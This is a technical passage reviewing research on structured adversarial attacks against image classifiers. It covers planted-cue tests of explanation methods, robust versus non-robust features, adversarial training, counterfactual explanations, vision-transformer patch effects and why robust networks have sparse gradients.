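Masking can also produce pictures unlike those the network was trained on. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) kept the 10% of features that explanation methods ranked highest in CIFAR-10 pictures and blacked out the rest. An automatic detector judged 99.99% of the results to be unlike the training data, compared with 10% of the original pictures. The label a network gives to such a picture may therefore be weak evidence of how it classifies complete ones.

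### Classifiers with a planted cue

These tests would be easier to judge if the correct answer were known, and an experimenter can arrange this by planting a cue during training. He and colleagues put a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave all of those pictures the same wrong label. The trained ResNet18 gave that label to 99.6% of test pictures with the square and was still 95.0% accurate on pictures without it. When it gives that label to a dog picture containing the square, the square is almost certainly the reason.

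The researchers then checked whether explanation methods found the square. One test follows the network as it learns the cue and measures how much of the square falls within a method's top-ranked 10% of features. This share should rise along with the probability of the planted label. Another gradually reveals the square to a fully trained network.

A method's results can differ sharply between the two tests. In He and colleagues' illustrations, plain gradients had a correlation of 0.979 with the network's behaviour in the first test but −0.880 in the second, where integrated gradients had 0.948. A high correlation can be misleading, because it measures only whether the two curves rise together. A method whose coverage rose steadily from 1% to 5% of the square could have a perfect correlation while missing almost all of the square.

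None of the ten methods in this study is an adversarial attack, so its results don't show how a structured perturbation would perform. The papers on StrAttack, GSE and ATOS support their claims about interpretability with saliency maps, which have no known correct answer. He and colleagues mention a related method, Neural Cleanse, which defends against planted cues. It works much like a sparse targeted attack, searching for a small mask and pattern that give many different pictures the same label. However, it looks for one pattern for the whole classifier instead of explaining a single picture.

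Testing a structured attack this way would be straightforward. On a picture with the white square, an untargeted attack should concentrate its changes there, even though the square fills only 1.6% of the picture. The smallest change that alters the predicted class should be smaller when confined to the white square than when confined to other 4 × 4 squares, and freezing the white square's pixels should make the attack much harder. If these predictions failed even though the search had succeeded, the perturbation's position would be a poor guide to what the classifier relies on in a case where we clearly know which region that is.

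Success would be weaker evidence, because a bright square in a fixed corner is much easier to find than the mixed cues in an ordinary photograph. The experimenter should also attack pictures without the square, using the planted label as the target. The perturbation would probably recreate part of the square in the corner, even though that corner had nothing to do with the original label.

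## How the patterns differ between kinds of classifier

The position of a perturbation also depends on the classifier's training and architecture. An attack that needs only faint changes on an ordinary network may need plainly visible ones on an adversarially trained network. Much of this difference arises because ordinary networks learn patterns that people cannot see. On a vision transformer, the changes may fill square blocks.

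### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of

the minimum over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)

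is still positive, which means that the feature predicts the label even after an attacker has done the worst to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Input a equals the label in 90% of pictures and the opposite of the label in the rest, while input b is always 0.05 times the label.

| | Feature a | Feature 20b |
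|---|---|---|
| Average of y·f | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average after the worst perturbation | 0.7 | −1 |

The non-robust feature is the better guide to the label, so training that rewards only accuracy has every reason to use it.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then made that label the official one. To a person, nearly every picture in the new training set has the wrong label. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels:

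| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, pictures unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same wrong target for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call new dogs cats. The network can classify new dogs correctly only by learning from the faint changes. Random targets are a weaker test because an attack can also add a trace of a robust feature, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a published comment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree and explain that they designed the fixed-target version to rule out this effect.

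A companion experiment removed the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each training picture, the researchers adjusted an unrelated picture until the two produced similar activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy and some robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the adjusted pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

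### Features or flaws of one network

Not every adversarial perturbation uses a feature of this kind. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built an attack that lowers the target label's loss on one network and the correct label's loss on ten others, which steers the search away from anything the networks have in common. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each change limited to 8 brightness levels. The last two rows come from a repeat of the relabelling experiment, in which each class received the next class's label.

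| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the perturbed pictures: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: next class's label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

These perturbations fool one network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Nakkiran calls them bugs. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that standard attacks can exploit such features. They add that networks trained with fixed wrong targets learn more from the faint changes than from the visible content. Nakkiran's figures support this for ℓ2 attacks (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for the ℓ∞ attack in the table, so which of the two contributes more depends on the attack.

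In a second experiment, Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 pictures that were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The ResNet18, which had memorised the wrong labels, failed on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01. A structured attack on this network would still return a region, even though the pictures contain no distinct regions, so the pattern an attack finds may have little to do with the picture.

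*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls samples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". The most practical way to tell which kind a single structured perturbation is would be to test whether it transfers. A patch probably uses a pattern in the data if it also fools freshly trained copies of the network, and probably doesn't otherwise.

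Researchers could also repeat the relabelling experiment with structured perturbations. The test pictures are unperturbed, so a new network that had learned only the shape or position of the patches would fail on them. If the network did well on them, the patches would have to contain patterns that help classify real photographs.

### Other explanations of what the patterns are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are useful in any general sense. They made pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features and used them for several kinds of training, including two that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. These are the resulting accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet as a share of the accuracy from ordinary pictures:

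| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning. They also find that the networks trained on "robust" pictures had only limited robustness against AutoAttack, which weakens the companion experiment. Neither result changes much for an investigator studying a supervised classifier, because such a classifier can rely on shortcuts whether or not other methods would learn them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can even mislead standard networks on unmodified photographs, and identifies a set of test pictures on which robust networks do better.

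Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If 50 features each overlap with a "beak" feature by 0.1, activating one of them by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to "beak", which the network can ignore, but activating all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.

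In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real network. On ResNet18, they showed only that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. If they are right, the pixels in a perturbation may activate features unrelated to either label.

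On all these accounts, a perturbation that covers a bird's head does not show that the classifier recognises a head. The attack may alter a fine texture there while leaving the beak and eye visibly unchanged. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes such features as noise-like when isolated. Structured attacks make this easy to overlook, because a compact patch on the head looks like a sensible explanation.

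Ilyas and colleagues warn that forcing explanations to look meaningful can hide features that an ordinary network uses. A group penalty can hide features in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that some features may escape people because those features are high-frequency patterns spread throughout the image. If a classifier relies on such a pattern, a structured attack would change one fragment of it, and the penalty would partly determine where that fragment is.

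### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training picture with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model to explain how this moves a classifier's sensitivity. The two classes are normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. If the inputs are independent, the best classifier gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Training against ℓ2 perturbations leaves the means unchanged but replaces each variance v with

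v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the allowed perturbation grows. With λ = 1, an example with two inputs gives:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for the first class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight after ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Weight after adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.09 |

Both inputs are equally informative, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But on the ordinary classifier, the shortest perturbation changes input 2 ten times as much as input 1. On the adversarially trained classifier, it changes input 1 about four times as much as input 2. Adversarial training has shifted the sensitivity from input 2 to input 1, where the classes differ most and a person would be more likely to see a difference.

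Structured attacks on real networks change in size as well. Sadiku and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet50 trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3. The table compares it with the standard ResNet50 from their main test, using 10,000 photographs for each network:

| | GSE, standard | GSE, adversarially trained | StrAttack, standard | StrAttack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
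| Success rate | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Pixels changed | 1,629 | 14,246 | 7,265 | 16,163 |
| Clusters | 8.4 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1.50 | 13.9 | 2.31 | 13.2 |

GSE changed almost nine times as many pixels on the adversarially trained network, and changed each one about three times as strongly. The number of clusters stayed almost the same, so the clusters were larger, at roughly 1,550 pixels instead of 190.

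The size of the perturbed region mainly measures robustness, so a larger region doesn't imply that the adversarially trained network uses more of the object. The total change was about 27 times as large (8.7 times the pixels at 3.1 times the strength). If the gap between the logits was similar, the network's response to each unit of change was about 27 times weaker. To keep changes weak, a solver then has to spread them over more pixels, whatever the picture shows.

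The choice of solver also mattered less on the adversarially trained network, where StrAttack changed only 13% more pixels than GSE, with a slightly smaller ℓ2 norm. On the standard network, it changed 4.5 times as many. A robust network may leave a solver less freedom in which pixels to change, which would make the region better evidence about the classifier. But two attacks can change the same number of pixels in different places, so measuring the overlap between their supports would be a better test.

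### Are visible changes counterfactual explanations?

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for the classifier to give it another label. For example, adding a shell to a picture of a slug might change the label to "snail". Heshmati and colleagues describe a counterfactual as the closest meaningful image that changes the predicted class, and they argue that ATOS produces such images when it attacks robust networks.

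Heshmati and colleagues tested a Swin-L transformer and a convolutional ConvNeXt-L, two of the most robust ImageNet networks on a public leaderboard. Both keep nearly 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. No attack produced invisible perturbations on these networks. They judge that, in the published examples, the ATOS perturbations resemble parts of the new class, while StrAttack's are less consistently meaningful and FWnucl's look like noise. They consider GSE's perturbations more relevant than StrAttack's but less reliable at changing the label.

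The evidence is one illustration with two photographs. Each appears with both networks, once with any wrong label allowed and once with the least likely label as the target, for a total of eight ATOS images. The paper gives no human ratings or measure of how meaningful the changes are. It also states that GSE and FWnucl do not always fool these networks, but the table it cites covers only standard networks. Sadiku and colleagues' test on the robust ResNet50 is better evidence for that claim. In that test, GSE failed on 1.5% of photographs and FWnucl on 65%.

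Untargeted attacks on the same photograph led both networks to label it "snail", but the changes to the photograph looked different. Heshmati and colleagues attribute the difference to each network's perspective. That is possible, but a non-convex search can also find different solutions on a single network. Several runs on each network, from slightly different starting points, would show whether the changes differ more between networks than within one.

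The untargeted attack also reportedly finds the label closest in meaning to the original. This follows largely from its design, because at every step it targets the most probable wrong label. The classifier had already ranked the labels before the attack changed the input.

A more basic problem is that the new label should be correct for a good counterfactual but wrong for a good adversarial example. If the attack draws a convincing shell on a slug, "snail" is a reasonable answer. If the picture still plainly shows a slug, the classifier is wrong, and the perturbation has exposed a weakness but would be a poor explanation for a person. The same optimisation problem can produce either result, so a person has to look at the picture to tell which it is.

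The ATOS objective contains the loss, the number of changed windows and the largest change, none of which favours a plausible shell over noise. Heshmati and colleagues report that on standard networks the perturbations fall partly on the object, but reflect how the network processes the image and are not meaningful to the human eye. Any meaning in the robust examples must therefore come mostly from the network's training.

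Calling the images counterfactual explanations is reasonable for robust networks if people who don't know the target label would give the altered image the same new label as the classifier. Showing the images to such people would be an inexpensive test. Even an image that passed would explain only what change could make the classifier label this slug a snail, not why it chose the original label.

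### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A network's architecture can also shape the perturbation. The square patches of a vision transformer such as ViT-s16 are 16 pixels wide, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network multiplies the 768 colour values of every patch by the same matrix E to get a vector, the patch's token, and the later layers receive only these tokens and their positions. If hᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to token i, the gradient for the pixels of patch i is

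Eᵀhᵢ.

Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border belong to different tokens, and hᵢ can be large for one token and small for the next. An attack that targets steep gradients may therefore fill one patch and stop at its edge. Within a patch, the gradient is always a mixture of the same patterns, the rows of E, whatever the image shows. A convolutional network has no comparable grid of separate squares, because its filters slide across the image and usually overlap.

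This fits the earlier chickadee photograph, in which the changes followed the patch grid even with the ungrouped versions of ATOS. Those versions are better evidence than the group-wise version, whose windows are 16 pixels wide, the same width as the patches. But they show the pattern in only one photograph, with one target label.

The blocks probably reflect both the image and the architecture. Which patches the attack chooses can depend on the bird, while the blocks have straight edges because the network divides its input into patches. To separate the two effects, a researcher can move the photograph eight pixels to the right and repeat the attack. Edges that stay at multiples of 16 pixels are due to the architecture, and if the perturbed region moves with the bird, its location depends on the image. To measure the effect over many photographs, the researcher could count how many patches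 each perturbation touches and compare this with the count after shifting the grid.

Which kind of network seems to rely on smaller regions depends on the attack. These are the average numbers of pixels that untargeted attacks changed in Heshmati and colleagues' tests. GSA-SCAD is an earlier attack, partly by the same researchers, that starts with a dense perturbation and gradually thins it out.

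| Attack | ResNet152 | ViT-s16 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 393 | 170 |
| GSA-SCAD | 503 | 142 |
| GSE | 558 | 374 |
| ATOS, pixel-wise | 98 | 211 |
| ATOS, group-wise | 666 | 860 |

Three attacks needed fewer pixels on the transformer, ViT-s16, than on ResNet152, while both versions of ATOS needed more. The smallest counts, 98 pixels for ResNet152 and 142 for ViT-s16, are the most informative because they are the tightest upper bounds on how many pixels an attack needs. These bounds are too close, and too likely to fall with better solvers, to show that either network relies on more local regions.

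Pixel counts can also mislead when the pictures differ in size. GSE changed 1,629 pixels on Sadiku and colleagues' standard ResNet50 and 941 on their transformer, ViT_B_16. But the pictures were 299 pixels wide for the ResNet50 and 224 for the transformer, so the shares changed were almost equal, at about 1.8% and 1.9%. With random targets, the shares did differ: GSE changed 13.4% of the picture on the ResNet50 and 5.3% on the transformer. StrAttack also changed more pixels on the ResNet50 in that setting, but the shares were similar (16.9% and 17.4%), so the difference under GSE may be due more to the attack than to the two architectures.

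### Why adversarial training can make gradients sparse

Adversarially trained networks often have sparse saliency maps, with a few strong points and little elsewhere. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical reason. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about gᵀδ. The largest possible rise is

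- ε‖g‖₁ if no entry of δ may exceed ε, and
- ε‖g‖₂ if the ℓ2 norm of δ may not exceed ε.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same ℓ2 norm, so training against ℓ2 attacks penalizes them equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2, so training against ℓ∞ attacks penalizes the sparse one less.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while the attack size and the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrink towards zero at matching rates. Along a subsequence, the trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers reach that minimum, the networks approach one with the smallest sum of its average gradient norm and a measure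 of its complexity.

The theorem applies to a method closely related to adversarial training and does not extend to deep networks, so the team measured gradients in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Training against larger ℓ∞ attacks lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm and increased the share of entries below a fixed threshold. That share would also rise if the whole gradient shrank, so the increase they found in Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the gradient's overall size, is more convincing. Neither ℓ2 training nor weight decay increased Hoyer sparsity, as the explanation predicts.

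Suppose a linear classifier's input has two regions, A and B, that carry the same information, but B's signal is only 0.9 times as strong as A's. To reach a lead of 1, the weights must satisfy w_A + 0.9·w_B = 1.

| Smallest norm | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

If we ignore weight decay, an ℓ∞-trained classifier doesn't use region B at all, while an ℓ2-trained one uses both regions almost equally. A perturbation that falls only on A would correctly show that the ℓ∞-trained classifier is insensitive to B, but not that B is uninformative or that a standard classifier ignores it. An investigator therefore can't explain a standard network by attacking a robust one, even if the robust network's perturbations are easier to read.

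The theory doesn't explain the regions that GSE found on the adversarially trained ResNet50, because that network was trained against ℓ2 attacks. A sparse gradient also doesn't guarantee a perturbation with small support. If the gradient's few nonzero entries are small, an attack that limits the size of each change may still have to alter many pixels.

The ℓ1 norm also does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the sensitive pixels in an ℓ∞-trained network can be few but scattered. If a group-wise attack on such a network returns a compact patch, the compactness may come from the attack's penalty.

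Sparse gradients also complicate comparisons with saliency maps. The adversarial saliency map and most structured attacks use the same gradients. If those gradients are close to zero over most of the image, the map and the perturbation will tend to overlap in the few remaining places. A robust network could then get a higher interpretability score than a standard one even if the position of the perturbation were no better evidence of what the classifier relies on.
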